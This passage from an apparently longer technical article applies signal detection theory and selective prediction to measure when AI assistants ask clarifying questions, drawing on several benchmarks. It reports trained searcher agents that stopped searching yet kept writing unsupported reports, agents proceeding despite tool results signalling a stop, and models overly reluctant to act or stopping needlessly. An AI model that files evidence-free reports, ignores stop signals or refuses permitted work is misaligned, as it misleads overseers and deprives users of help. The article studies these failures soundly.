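| 400 | 99.3% | 100% | 21.8% | 22% |
| 500 | 99.5% | 100% | 19.2% | 19% |

Between training steps 300 and 400, the system went from almost always searching to never searching. Nearly all runs now produced an answer, which would look like a great improvement on its own, but the share of those answers that were correct fell from about 52% to 22%. The searchers also kept writing reports, now with no evidence behind them. In the final test, the system never searched in 20,000 runs and scored 17.8%, compared with 28.6% for the same team without training.

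This shows only that searching decreased. A system that never searches has a hit rate and a false-alarm rate of zero, so d′ cannot be calculated. Sun and colleagues did not isolate the cause, but they point out that a reward for the final answer gives every searcher in a run the same credit, even one whose report the leader ignored. Stopping the search may also have been an easy way to finish more runs. The leader received a small bonus for search activity throughout, but this did not prevent the collapse. When the searchers instead learned from a teacher model already trained to search, the team averaged 5.4 searches per question and scored 38.7%.

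For similar reasons, an assistant that learns from completed tasks could stop asking its user questions. A question delays completion, and its effect on the result is hard to trace.

### Long conversations

An assistant might also ask less as a conversation goes on. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on 6,120 simulated dialogues that began with an ambiguous request. After the first clarifying question, the simulated user might give a precise, vague, off-topic, contradictory or false reply, or refuse to clarify. At each turn the model had to either ask or answer. All ten scored lower on the third turn than on the first. GPT-4.1 fell from 78% to 56%, and the small model Qwen-2.5-7B fell from 87% to 21%. Luo and colleagues conclude that models increasingly answer too early as dialogues get longer.

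Their figures support a weaker conclusion. They give each model two scores for the second turn, one averaged over types of user and one over types of ambiguity. For Llama-3.1-8B these are 71.2% and 38.0%. Multiplying the 71.2% by the model's first-turn score of 53.4% gives 38.0%, and the same calculation reproduces the lower score to within a point for all ten models. The lower scores therefore seem to count a model as right only if it was also right on the turn before. Scores calculated this way fall with every turn even if the model's behavior stays the same.

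Separating the scores by type of user avoids this problem. On the second turn, a question is still needed when the user has been vague, off topic, contradictory or wrong. Six of the ten models asked more often in these cases than they had on the first turn, and four asked less often. Qwen-2.5-7B had by far the largest drop, from 87% to 45%. Some models answer too early once a conversation is under way, but this is not a general rule.

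The models seem to differ mostly in their threshold for asking. On the second turn, Gemini 2.5 Flash asked in 93% of the cases that needed a question, about twice as often as Qwen-2.5-7B. But it also asked in 68% of the cases where the user had replied precisely or refused to clarify, compared with 15% for Qwen. By these rates, the two were almost equally good at recognizing when to ask (d′ of about 1.0 for Gemini and 0.9 for Qwen). The benchmark's dialogues have at most three turns, so it cannot show what happens over months of use.

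### When silence counts as approval

An assistant that asks a question finds out whether its guess was right. If it acts without asking, it finds out only if the user notices a mistake and complains.

Online learning theory, which studies learners that make one decision after another, models this problem as apple tasting. A learner sees apples one at a time and decides from their appearance which to taste. Tasting an apple reveals whether it is good, but the learner never finds out about an apple it rejects. If it wrongly concludes that spotted apples are bad, it rejects them all and never gets the evidence that would correct it. Asking a question is like tasting an apple. Once an assistant decides that a kind of task needs no questions, it stops getting the answers that could show otherwise.

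The problem gets worse if the assistant counts silence as approval. Take the previous section's user, who wants an aisle seat 80% of the time but happened to choose one eight times in a row, so that the assistant stopped asking at 90% confidence. Suppose the user corrects 30% of the wrong bookings and puts up with the rest. The assistant then records a contrary choice in only 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of bookings and an approval in the other 94%. An early correction may make it ask again for a while, but in the long run its estimate settles near 94% and it acts alone. In general, the estimate approaches

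1 − (error rate × share of errors the user corrects).

This user would have to correct more than half of the mistakes to bring the estimate below 90%. Otherwise the assistant's own bookings keep confirming its belief.

In this example the asking threshold stays at 90%. The assistant has lost sensitivity because it treats bookings that nobody checked as if the user had chosen them, so it no longer detects how little evidence it has of the user's preferences. The calculation shows how this can happen, but not how common it is in deployed assistants.

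One remedy is for the assistant to occasionally ask questions in randomly chosen tasks that it would otherwise handle alone. The choice has to be random because an assistant that asks only when it is unsure will never check the cases where it is confidently wrong.

The table shows what the consequences of this would be for the same user, assuming that the user never corrects a booking and the assistant counts only real answers. Each random question has a one in five chance of getting the answer "window". That answer will usually bring the estimate below 90% and make the assistant start asking again.

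| Share of bookings with a random question | Average number of bookings until a "window" answer | Wrong seats before then | Unneeded questions per 100 bookings if the user always wants the aisle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 19 | 5 |
| 10% | 50 | 9 | 10 |
| 20% | 25 | 4 | 20 |

The assistant needs five random questions on average to discover its mistake, however often it asks them. Asking more often means fewer wrong seats in the meantime, but it burdens users whose preferences the assistant has learned correctly. A developer could reduce that burden by having the assistant ask less often as reassuring answers accumulate, while still asking more often where errors do more harm.

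Random questions also help distinguish learning from disengagement. Assistants A, B and C from the first section each handle about 880 of every thousand tasks alone. Asking at random in 5% of those tasks would add about 44 questions for each assistant. These would catch about one missed question for A, which has learned its user's preferences, but about ten each for B and C, which are disengaged.

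Random questions work slowly for rare tasks. If a task comes up once a week, an assistant that asks at random 5% of the time will take 20 weeks on average to ask about it. Random questions also don't protect against a single irreversible mistake, such as permanently deleting the wrong files, so actions like that need a fixed rule.

### Training an assistant to ask

One-sided feedback also affects training. In reinforcement learning, a model makes several attempts at a problem, and training reinforces the behavior in the more successful attempts. If no attempt includes a question, the results cannot show that a question would have helped.

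Cook, Antognini and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning*, dealt with this by inserting questions into the training examples. A "student" model solved mathematics problems in conversation with a "teacher" that had the solution. Before reinforcement learning, the student went through a stage called Q-priming, in which it trained on dialogues where the researchers had randomly replaced some of its wrong answers with questions. The chance of a replacement shrank by a quarter with each turn, so most questions came early. To make the questions useful, the researchers let the student see the solution while writing them.

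Cook and colleagues tested the trained model on problems that a simulated user revealed piece by piece. It was over five times as likely as the original to ask a clarifying question, and it made far fewer premature attempts to answer. Without Q-priming, the model learned to ask questions only slowly during reinforcement learning. They do not give a false-alarm rate, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model also began to ask questions when no information was missing.

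Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, measured both rates. Their method, CIGAsk, adds two rewards to the usual one for a correct answer. One is for useful questions. A separate, unchanging copy of the model estimates the probability of the correct answer with and without the user's reply, and the question earns a reward in proportion to

log P(correct answer, with the reply) − log P(correct answer, without it).

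This reward is one-sided because it gives no signal when the model doesn't ask. The other reward addresses this with labels that mark each request as ambiguous or clear. The model gains 0.3 points for asking about an ambiguous request and loses 0.3 for not asking. It also loses 0.3 for asking about a clear request, and gets nothing for not asking.

Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about financial tables, with GPT-4o playing the user. In a typical ambiguous request, the user asked for an amount without specifying the year. Before reinforcement learning, the model never asked anything. The table compares four versions of the training. The d′ values are calculated from the two rates, and the answer score measures overlap with the correct answer, from 0 to 1.

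| Rewards used | Asks when ambiguous | Asks when clear | d′ | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 8.7% | 3.5% | 0.5 | 0.68 |
| Correct answers and useful questions | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.8 | 0.74 |
| Correct answers and asking at the right time | 76.3% | 16.7% | 1.7 | 0.74 |
| All three | 87.3% | 26.0% | 1.8 | 0.80 |

The reward for asking at the right time had the largest effect on when the model asked. The rise in false alarms shows that this reward lowered the asking threshold, but it also greatly improved sensitivity. The reward for useful questions mainly improved what the model asked. For example, the model learned to ask which year the user meant, whereas an untrained model asked for "more context" and got no useful information. Each version had only one training run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

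Even the best version asked many unnecessary questions. About 16% of the requests in this dataset are ambiguous, and at that rate the model would ask a question in about 36% of all tasks. Six in ten of those questions would be about clear requests. But it asked about only 6% to 9% of general-knowledge questions unlike those in its training.

CIGAsk's simulated user always had a clear goal and answered accurately, but real users may not. The method also needs a label for every training request, and records of an assistant's daily use contain no such labels. Asking questions at random could supply some of them, because each answer shows whether the assistant would have been wrong to go ahead without asking.

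## Separating the ability to notice from the readiness to ask

An assistant may fail to ask a needed question because the task looked routine to it, in which case it has to get better at noticing when to ask. If it saw a reason to ask and went ahead anyway, a change in its instructions may be enough. Psychologists faced a similar problem in studying how people detect faint sounds and lights, because a person who reports few sounds may have poor hearing or may be reluctant to say "yes". They developed signal detection theory to separate these two explanations.

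### Two distributions and a threshold

The theory assumes that each task gives the assistant some amount of evidence that a question is needed, such as two contacts with the same name or an unusually large payment. Tasks that need a question give more evidence on average than tasks that don't, but the two groups overlap because a harmless request can look doubtful and a risky one can look routine. In the simplest version, the evidence in each group follows a bell curve (a normal distribution) with the same spread. The assistant asks whenever the evidence exceeds its threshold.

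Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the centers of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. The asking threshold, c, is the distance from the midpoint between the centers to the point where the assistant starts to ask. At c = 0, the assistant misses needed questions as often as it asks unneeded ones. If c is positive, the assistant needs more evidence before it asks, so misses are more frequent than unneeded questions.

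Nobody can observe the curves directly, but the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F are enough to work out both numbers. The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations: z(0.50) = 0, z(0.80) = 0.84 and z(0.10) = −1.28. The assistant in the first section began by asking in 10% of the tasks that needed no question, so its threshold was 1.28 above the center of those tasks. It asked in 80% of the tasks that did need one, so its threshold was 0.84 below their center. The centers were therefore 1.28 + 0.84 = 2.12 apart. In general,

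d′ = z(H) − z(F).

The midpoint was half of 2.12, or 1.06, above the center of the ordinary tasks. The threshold was 0.22 beyond that. In general,

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)].

The table applies these formulas to the three assistants whose asking rates fell from 31% to about 12%. The last column gives the threshold's distance from the center of the ordinary tasks, which is −z(F).

| | H | F | d′ | c | Threshold above ordinary tasks |
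|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.80 | 0.10 | 2.12 | 0.22 | 1.28 |
| Assistant A | 0.80 | 0.04 | 2.59 | 0.45 | 1.75 |
| Assistant B | 0.30 | 0.04 | 1.23 | 1.14 | 1.75 |
| Assistant C | 0.37 | 0.007 | 2.12 | 1.39 | 2.46 |

As expected, C's sensitivity is unchanged. A now separates the two groups better than at the start, because matters the user has settled no longer look doubtful.

Assistant B has lost over 40% of its sensitivity, and its c has risen by 0.92. About half of that rise follows from the lost sensitivity, because as the tasks that need a question become more like ordinary ones, the midpoint moves toward the ordinary tasks and away from the threshold. The other half is a real change in B's threshold, from 1.28 to 1.75. If the threshold had stayed at 1.28, B would still ask in 21% of its tasks. If c had stayed at 0.22, B would ask in 34% of them, more than at the start,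 because the extra false alarms would outnumber the lost hits. So a loss of sensitivity does not always lower the asking rate, and c can rise without the assistant becoming more reluctant to ask.

### The best threshold depends on how rare needed questions are

The best threshold is the one that minimizes the expected cost of both kinds of error. An unneeded question costs the user an interruption. A missed question costs the harm of the error, minus the interruption that the user was spared. If the assistant knows the share of tasks that need a question, π, the best threshold is

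c = (1 ÷ d′) × ln[((1 − π) ÷ π) × (cost of an unneeded question ÷ cost of a missed one)].

When few tasks need a question, even fairly strong evidence for asking is more likely to come from an ordinary task that happens to look doubtful, so the assistant should require more evidence before it interrupts. The table shows the effect for an assistant whose sensitivity stays at 2.12.

| Tasks that need a question | Best c, error 2.5 times as bad as a question | Hit rate | Missed questions per 1,000 tasks | Best c, error 11 times as bad | Hit rate | Missed questions per 1,000 tasks |
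|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.21 | 80% | 59 | −0.69 | 96% | 12 |
| 10% | 0.84 | 59% | 41 | −0.05 | 87% | 13 |
| 3% | 1.45 | 35% | 19 | 0.55 | 69% | 9 |

If errors are 2.5 times as bad as questions, an ideal assistant that started with a hit rate of 80% would let it fall to 59% and then 35% as it learned its user's preferences. It would miss fewer questions overall but a larger share of those still needed. It would look disengaged if judged by its hit rate alone, even though it was balancing errors against questions correctly. If errors are more serious, the hit rate falls later and less steeply.

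A fairer test is to compare an assistant's threshold with the best one for its situation. At the lower penalty for error, the best c for A is 0.69. Its actual c is 0.45, so it asks slightly more readily than it should. The best c is 0.36 for B and 0.21 for C, but their actual values are 1.14 and 1.39, so both ask much less readily than they should. C's threshold would be right if only about 3% of its tasks needed a question, but 30% do.

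Human inspectors show a similar effect. People who search X-ray images for weapons or tumors miss a larger share of them when they are rare, and much of the change comes from a higher threshold for reporting one. People on long watches also detect less over time, in some tasks because their threshold rises and in others because their sensitivity falls. The effect of rarity is the closer parallel to an AI assistant, because software does not tire.

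Language models do respond to information about rarity, though not always by the right amount. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six open models whether German texts were by a human or an AI. He tested each model before and after post-training, which turns a raw language model into an assistant. Some prompts stated that 20% of the texts were by an AI and others that 80% were. By the laws of probability, this difference should shift a judge's log-odds by

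ln(0.8 ÷ 0.2) − ln(0.2 ÷ 0.8) = ln 16 ≈ 2.77,

whatever the text. The raw models shifted by less than this, and most of the post-trained ones by more. If the same holds for asking questions, an assistant that is told they are seldom needed could raise its threshold too far.

### What changes from one model to the next

*AgentAbstain* is a benchmark that pairs tasks an agent should carry out with near-identical ones where it should stop. It includes a signal detection analysis of 17 models, in which a hit is stopping when the agent should, whether by asking, refusing or reporting a problem, and a false alarm is stopping when it should have acted. Sensitivity ranged from 0.99 for GPT-4o to 2.06 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Every model had a positive threshold (c), which means it leaned toward acting. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 had almost the same sensitivity (1.78 and 1.73) but very different thresholds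 (0.47 and 0.01).

The table compares three pairs of models from the same families. The last two columns follow from d′ and c.

| Model | d′ | c | Stops when it should | Stops when it should act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.27 | 0.49 | 56% | 13% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.32 | 0.76 | 46% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.37 | 0.13 | 71% | 21% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.78 | 0.47 | 66% | 9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.49 | 0.85 | 46% | 5% |
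| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.06 | 0.56 | 68% | 6% |

Like assistant C, the newer DeepSeek model stops less often because its threshold for stopping is higher, while its sensitivity, or ability to recognize when it should stop, is practically unchanged. *AgentAbstain* suggests that rewarding action during training could produce this pattern, though the benchmark cannot show how DeepSeek trained its models.

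Both numbers rose from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 is better at telling the two kinds of task apart, but it stops in a slightly smaller share of the tasks where it should. With GPT-5.4's threshold, it would have stopped in about 78% of those tasks and in 15% of the tasks where it should act. Looking only at missed questions would suggest that the newer model had become less perceptive. Gemini 3.1 Pro stops far more often than Gemini 3 Flash when it should, with almost no additional false alarms.

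In some of the benchmark's tasks, the reason to stop appears only in the result of a tool the agent uses, such as a record marked as confidential. In 74% of the failures on these tasks, the agent had already received that result and went ahead anyway. In another 23%, it never came across the information. An agent can receive information without recognizing what it means, so the 74% figure doesn't establish that most failures come from a high threshold. In one task, a user's location log placed them at two points about 7 km apart within ten minutes. None of the models examined on this task noticed that this was implausible for someone on foot, even though they had received the log, which shows a lack of sensitivity.

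### Moving the threshold alone

A threshold calculated from hits and false alarms is hard to compare across benchmarks, because it depends on which examples each benchmark includes. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, dealt with this by computing the strength of the evidence with a rule. Their test, FLIPACT, has 1,880 questions about whether to use a tool in a physical situation. Each situation is some number of steps away from normal, and each tool moves it by some number of steps. The evidence score is

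distance from normal before using the tool − distance from normal afterwards.

For example, a humidifier that adds two steps of moisture brings a very dry room back to normal and scores +2. In a dangerously wet room, the same humidifier makes things two steps worse and scores −2. The model should answer "yes" only when the score is above zero, so the correct answer depends on the state of the room as well as on what a humidifier does.

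The researchers measured how often each of 44 open models said "yes" at each score and fitted a curve to each model's results. The steepness of the curve is the model's sensitivity, and the score at which it crosses 50% is its threshold. Because this is a threshold for acting, a high value means that the model holds back, which is the opposite of what a high asking threshold means.

Sensitivity generally rose with size within a family of models. In Qwen3, for instance, it rose from 0.34 at 4 billion parameters to 0.58 at 32 billion. Size did not determine the threshold, however. Two releases of Mistral-Small, both with 24 billion parameters, had thresholds of +2.18 and −1.10, so the first was reluctant to act and the second was too ready to.

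Most of the models were too reluctant to act, though in some this was mainly a preference for the word "no". Dong and colleagues reversed the question, for example by asking whether using the tool would be a mistake. Once they removed the preference for "no", the three Qwen3.5 models and one other showed little reluctance. The other twelve models they checked this way remained reluctant.

Dong and colleagues then tried to change the threshold without changing sensitivity. They found a direction in each model's internal activations that separated its "yes" answers from its "no" answers, and pushed the activations along it while the model was running, a technique called steering. On a separate benchmark of tool-calling decisions, steering made all five models in the main experiment more ready to act. But the researchers had picked steering strengths that kept d′ within 25% of its original value,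 so this result is weak evidence that steering leaves sensitivity unchanged. In a wider test of sixteen models, only four passed both checks meant to rule out the possibility that any push of the same size would have had as large an effect.

A further experiment gave better evidence. The researchers trained four models to imitate steered copies of themselves, then tested them without steering. On questions held back from training, Qwen3-8B's threshold moved from +2.33 to −2.11, and none of the four showed a significant change in sensitivity. Although the training questions were about humidifiers and ice packs, all four models also became readier to act on other benchmarks, including one where the model must decide whether it has enough information to solve a problem or needs to ask for more. Their ability to rank the cases correctly hardly changed, so they had in effect become like assistant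 C.

Sensitivity was harder to raise. Training on the correct FLIPACT answers raised Qwen3-8B's sensitivity from 0.47 to 1.09 and its accuracy from 60% to 78%, and moved its threshold close to zero. But the gain in sensitivity did not carry over to the other benchmarks. This fits the CIGAsk results in the previous section, where a model trained to ask about financial tables seldom asked about other subjects.

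### What instructions can change

Developers usually adjust an assistant's behavior through its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before the user's request. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) tested 13 models with 72 such prompts. Each prompt emphasized one of eight priorities, such as answering directly, refusing harmful requests or clarifying unclear ones. The wording was vague, explicit, or explicit with a rule for doubtful cases. The study counted a refusal of an unsafe request as a hit and a refusal of a safe one as a false alarm.

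Whether a prompt emphasized answering or refusing had a much larger effect on the threshold (c) than on sensitivity (d′). After allowing for the other factors, this choice accounted for 29% of the variation in c and 8% in d′. The average c was 0.55 when prompts emphasized answering and 0.30 when they emphasized refusing, and all 13 models showed a decrease. More detailed prompts lowered c from 0.51 to 0.36 while d′ stayed at about 2.4, so the models became more willing to refuse but not noticeably better at recognizing what to refuse.

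The analysis counted clarifying questions as non-refusals, so its refusal results do not measure how often models asked. The same study found that prompts emphasizing clarification raised the share of clarifying replies from 32.3% to 47.4%, but it did not measure how many of those questions were needed. It tested the three frontier models on only 28 to 30 requests each, though the main pattern also held for the ten open models, which it tested on 850.

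In an experiment closer to an assistant's daily work, *AgentAbstain* reran the benchmark with one of two additions to the system prompt. The mild addition was one sentence allowing the agent to ask or decline if something was unclear. The strong one told it to check for ambiguity, contradictions and missing tools, to be careful with irreversible actions, and to stop if any check failed.

| Model | No addition (d′, c) | Mild addition (d′, c) | Strong addition (d′, c) |
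|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.49, 0.85 | 1.72, 0.42 | 1.90, 0.24 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.32, 0.76 | 1.35, 0.38 | 1.80, 0.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.73, 0.01 | 1.79, −0.34 | 1.77, −0.65 |

Both additions lowered the threshold of every model. The strong one also raised the sensitivity of Gemini and DeepSeek, probably because it listed the problems to look for. Whoever wrote the list knew which problems the benchmark contained, so a developer who has to guess what will go wrong should expect a smaller benefit. Claude Opus 4.7 already had a nearly neutral threshold, and the strong addition lowered its overall score. The share of tasks in which it stopped unnecessarily rose from 19% to 41%.

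These results suggest that if an assistant's threshold has risen but its sensitivity has held, as with C, an instruction to ask more readily should recover many of the missed questions. The same instruction would make B ask many more unneeded questions. To get back to a hit rate of 80%, B would have to ask in about 35% of the tasks that need no question, compared with 10% at the start.

However, even an instruction to be careful can affect sensitivity. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) studied small models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, answering factual questions. It measured how well the probability a model assigns to its own answer separates right answers from wrong ones. A cautious prompt made two of the models refuse 8% to 11% of the questions. The prompt barely moved their thresholds but lowered their sensitivity by 0.11 to 0.25.

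### When the two measures mislead

Both formulas assume that the two curves have the same spread, but Cacioli found that in the models he tested, the evidence varied more for correct answers than for wrong ones. In the two models trained to follow instructions, the spread for wrong answers was only about 0.5 to 0.65 times the spread for correct ones.

If the evidence that a question is needed behaves similarly, d′ can change when only the threshold has moved, or stay the same when sensitivity has fallen. A measure called d_a corrects for this. With *s* as the spread for ordinary tasks divided by the spread for tasks that need a question,

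d_a = √(2 ÷ (1 + *s*²)) × [z(H) − *s* × z(F)].

When *s* = 1, this is the same as d′. With *s* = 0.6, the assistant's sensitivity was 1.95 at the start, and assistant C's is 1.39. C would then have both lost sensitivity and raised its threshold, although its d′ stayed at 2.12. A single pair of hit and false-alarm rates isn't enough to estimate *s*. A developer needs pairs at several thresholds, which they can get, for example, by having the assistant rate how strongly each task calls for a question. Both *AgentAbstain* and the study by Gupta and Tanwisuth use the formulas for equal spreads, so their smaller differences in d′ deserve some caution.

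Sensitivity is also hard to measure when an assistant almost always does the same thing. One that never asks has no defined d′, like the system in the previous section that stopped searching. The usual remedy, which Gupta and Tanwisuth also use, is to add half a response to each count and one to each total. But this can give a positive d′ to an assistant that treated every task the same. If it asks no questions in 30 tasks that need one and 70 that do not, its corrected rates are 0.5 ÷ 31 and 0.5 ÷ 71, which give a d′ of 0.31. Laubrock also found near-constant answers. In 23 of 36 conditions, the model gave the same answer to over 95% of the texts. He used the probabilities each model gave to the two answer words to measure how strongly it leaned toward one, and calculated sensitivity from these measurements. A developer with access to an assistant's probabilities could do the same for "ask"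 and "go ahead".

Sensitivity measured from a model's answers can also understate the information in its internal activations. Laubrock trained simple classifiers on the models' activations, and on newspaper texts these separated human from AI writing with a median d′ of 2.66, while the answers of Qwen3-8B after post-training had a d′ of −1.01. The negative value means that the model used the information the wrong way round, leaning more strongly toward "AI" for human texts than for AI texts. No threshold can produce that, because moving a threshold changes the answers to all texts in the same direction.

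Post-training lowered the sensitivity of these judgments by 0.34 on average, but it improved the models' judgments of whether negated statements were true. Cacioli's comparison of a raw Llama model with its instruction-tuned version suggests instead that the threshold changed while sensitivity stayed almost the same. Training can apparently affect either sensitivity or threshold, so knowing that an assistant's model has been retrained is not enough to tell which one has changed.

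The same goes for temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. When Cacioli raised it from 0.1 to 2.0, the threshold rose as expected, but measured sensitivity also rose, by every measure that did not depend on the shape of the curves. One model's accuracy fell from 59% to 34%, so it had not become more knowledgeable. A higher temperature changes which answers a model gives and spreads out their probabilities, which makes right and wrong answers easier to tell apart. By contrast, stated base rates in Laubrock's experiments moved the threshold in 48 of 72 comparisons and left sensitivity roughly unchanged.

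Both measures also depend on the tasks. Gupta and Tanwisuth found that absolute values of d′ changed on a smaller set of requests. Across 18 models, Dong and colleagues found practically no correlation between a model's threshold on FLIPACT and its threshold on the benchmark of tool calls. An easier mix of tasks can therefore reproduce A's 2.59 as well as A's asking rate. Testing the assistant on the same tasks before and after removes this ambiguity.

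Combining different kinds of task can make an assistant seem less sensitive than it is. Suppose an assistant has a d′ of 2 both for missing facts and for missing permissions, but asks about permissions readily (c = −0.5) and about facts reluctantly (c = 1). If half of the tasks are of each kind, the combined rates are H = 0.72 and F = 0.17, which give a d′ of only 1.54. If the assistant later becomes more reluctant to ask about facts alone, the combined d′ will change even though its sensitivity has not. Developers should therefore calculate d′ and c separately for facts, permissions and decisions beyond the assistant's competence.

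That takes many labeled tasks. With 100 tasks, 30 of which need a question, the starting assistant's d′ of 2.12 has a margin of error of about ±0.65. Comparing two samples of that size, one before and one after, would not reliably show even B's fall to 1.23. With 1,000 tasks in each sample, the margin shrinks to about ±0.2 and the fall would be clear.

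## Comparing error rates when the assistant handles more tasks alone

When an assistant asks fewer questions, it handles more tasks alone, and most of the added tasks are ones it used to be unsure about. Its error rate on the tasks it handles alone can therefore rise even if the assistant has improved. Selective prediction, the study of systems that answer some cases and decline to answer the rest, offers a fairer comparison.

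### Coverage and selective risk

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out the best rule for rejecting doubtful cases in pattern recognition, and how a system's error rate depends on its rejection rate. The cost rule in the first section has the same form. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, defined coverage as the share of cases a system answers, and risk as its average loss on those cases. Later work calls this selective risk. For an assistant, coverage is 1 − the asking rate, and

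selective risk = errors in tasks handled without asking ÷ tasks handled without asking.

To compare different levels of coverage, a developer ranks the tasks by how confident the assistant is that it can handle them correctly. If the developer counts only the top-ranked tasks, coverage is low and the error rate is usually low too. The developer then adds the remaining tasks in order, one at a time, and plots the selective risk at each step to draw the risk–coverage curve.

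In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) applied such curves to neural networks and devised a way to choose a confidence cutoff that keeps the error rate below a target with high probability. One of their networks misclassified about 6.5% of a set of small photographs. When it left out the 21% it was least confident about, its error rate on the rest was 0.9%.

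Coverage is the share of tasks an assistant handles alone, and the curve plots its error rate against coverage. If the assistant has only raised its threshold for asking, it acts at lower confidence, so its coverage rises along the same curve. If it has learned its user's preferences, the curve is lower, with fewer errors at the same coverage. If it has lost sensitivity, the curve is higher because more of its errors are in tasks it is confident about.

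An assistant can handle the right number of tasks alone and still choose some of the wrong ones. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to decide, before attempting a mathematics problem, whether to solve it or pass it to a stronger system. One version chose to solve 82.4% of the problems and was able to solve 81.8%. But only 79.0% of its decisions were right, compared with the 81.8% that would have been right if it had attempted every problem. A version trained with reinforcement learning got 87.8% of its decisions right.

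### Ten tasks, before and after

Suppose a developer has an assistant attempt ten tasks without asking anything, checks each result, and ranks the tasks by the assistant's confidence. In everyday use, the assistant at first handles the top five alone and asks about the other five. Some months later, it handles the top eight alone. The table shows the original version of the assistant and three possible later versions.

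| Version | Results, most confident first | Error rate, first 5 tasks | Error rate, first 8 tasks | Error rate, all 10 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | ✓✓✓✓✗✗✓✗✓✗ | 20% | 37.5% | 40% |
| Raised its asking threshold | ✓✓✓✓✗✗✓✗✓✗ | 20% | 37.5% | 40% |
| Learned preferences | ✓✓✓✓✓✗✗✓✓✗ | 0% | 25% | 30% |
| Lost sensitivity | ✓✗✓✓✗✓✗✗✓✓ | 40% | 50% | 40% |

At equal coverage, only the version that learned has a lower error rate than the original. Its error rate is 25% in the first eight tasks, where the original's would have been 37.5%, and zero in the first five, where the original's was 20%. The version with a raised threshold has the same error rate as the original at every level of coverage, and the one that lost sensitivity has a higher error rate at both five and eight tasks. To a developer who looks only at the tasks each version handles alone, all three later versions would seem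 worse, because the error rate rises from 20% to 37.5%, 25% or 50%.

As with d′, the comparison also has to use the same tasks. Suppose six of the original ten tasks are routine, and the assistant's four errors are all in the other four. If nine of the next ten tasks are routine, the assistant will make one error at full coverage instead of four, even though it has not improved.

Comparing error rates requires far more than ten tasks. Even if a developer finds 10 errors in 100 tasks, the true error rate could be from about 5% to 18%.

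### Separating accuracy from self-knowledge

Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it, where lower is better. As *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) explains, this area is the average selective risk over evenly spaced levels of coverage. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) points out that it depends on both how often the system is wrong and how well its confidence ranks its answers. A more accurate assistant can therefore seem better at knowing its limits even when it is worse.

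Another assistant gets nine of the ten tasks right, and its only error is on the task it was fifth most confident about. Its area is less than half that of the original version, even though it was more confident about that error than about five of its correct results.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only the ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct result has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. The original version has 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of a correct and a wrong result, and the correct one ranks higher in 19 of them, so its AUROC is about 0.79.

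| Version | Accuracy | Area under risk–coverage curve | Excess area | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60% | 0.193 | 0.080 | 0.79 |
| Learned preferences | 70% | 0.122 | 0.058 | 0.81 |
| Lost sensitivity | 60% | 0.359 | 0.246 | 0.50 |
| Nine of ten right | 90% | 0.085 | 0.075 | 0.44 |

The version that learned gets more tasks right, so its area is much smaller than before. Its AUROC is almost the same because it is hardly better at predicting which tasks it will get wrong.

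Excess area is meant to correct for accuracy by subtracting the smallest area possible with the same number of errors. According to *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025), even this measure depends on accuracy. In the example, the assistant with nine correct results still has a better excess area than the original version, despite its worse ranking.

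Refinement, a term from the evaluation of weather forecasts, measures how well confidence sorts tasks into groups with different error rates. It is the average of *q*(1 − *q*) over the groups, where *q* is the share of correct results in a group, and lower is better. The original assistant got 80% of its five most confident tasks right and 40% of the other five, which gives a refinement of 0.20. After it lost sensitivity, it got 60% right in both groups, which gives 0.24. Without any grouping, the result is also 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so the assistant's confidence no longer helped predict which tasks it would get right.

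That baseline depends on accuracy, so the fair comparison is the share of it that the grouping removes, which is 17% before and none after. Refinement would be just as good if the *less* confident group were more accurate, so a developer should also check AUROC.

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI systems on audit questions about patient records in 750 cases. GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To reach 76% reliability with help from reviewers, who were assumed to get 90% of their cases right, GPT-5.4 had to pass on 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%. An assistant that is better at ranking its answers by how likely they are to be right could therefore ask about a quarter fewer questions at the same reliability, even if it is no more accurate on its own.

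The area also gives great weight to confident mistakes. With ten tasks, an error in the most confident one adds 29 times as much to the area as an error in the least confident. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) calls this excessive and proposes dividing the errors at each level of coverage by *all* tasks, including those the system declined, which reduces the ratio to ten. The area then equals the average share of all tasks that end in a silent failure, an error with no question to warn the user.

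### One threshold for different groups

An average curve can hide large differences between groups of users. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial AI services on 1,000 short requests, such as asking for the time, in each of 51 languages. The rule was to handle a request automatically if the service was at least 90% confident about what the user wanted, and otherwise to pass it to a person. One service, gpt-6-luna, handled 59% of the requests in English, 36% in Swahili and 27% in Javanese.

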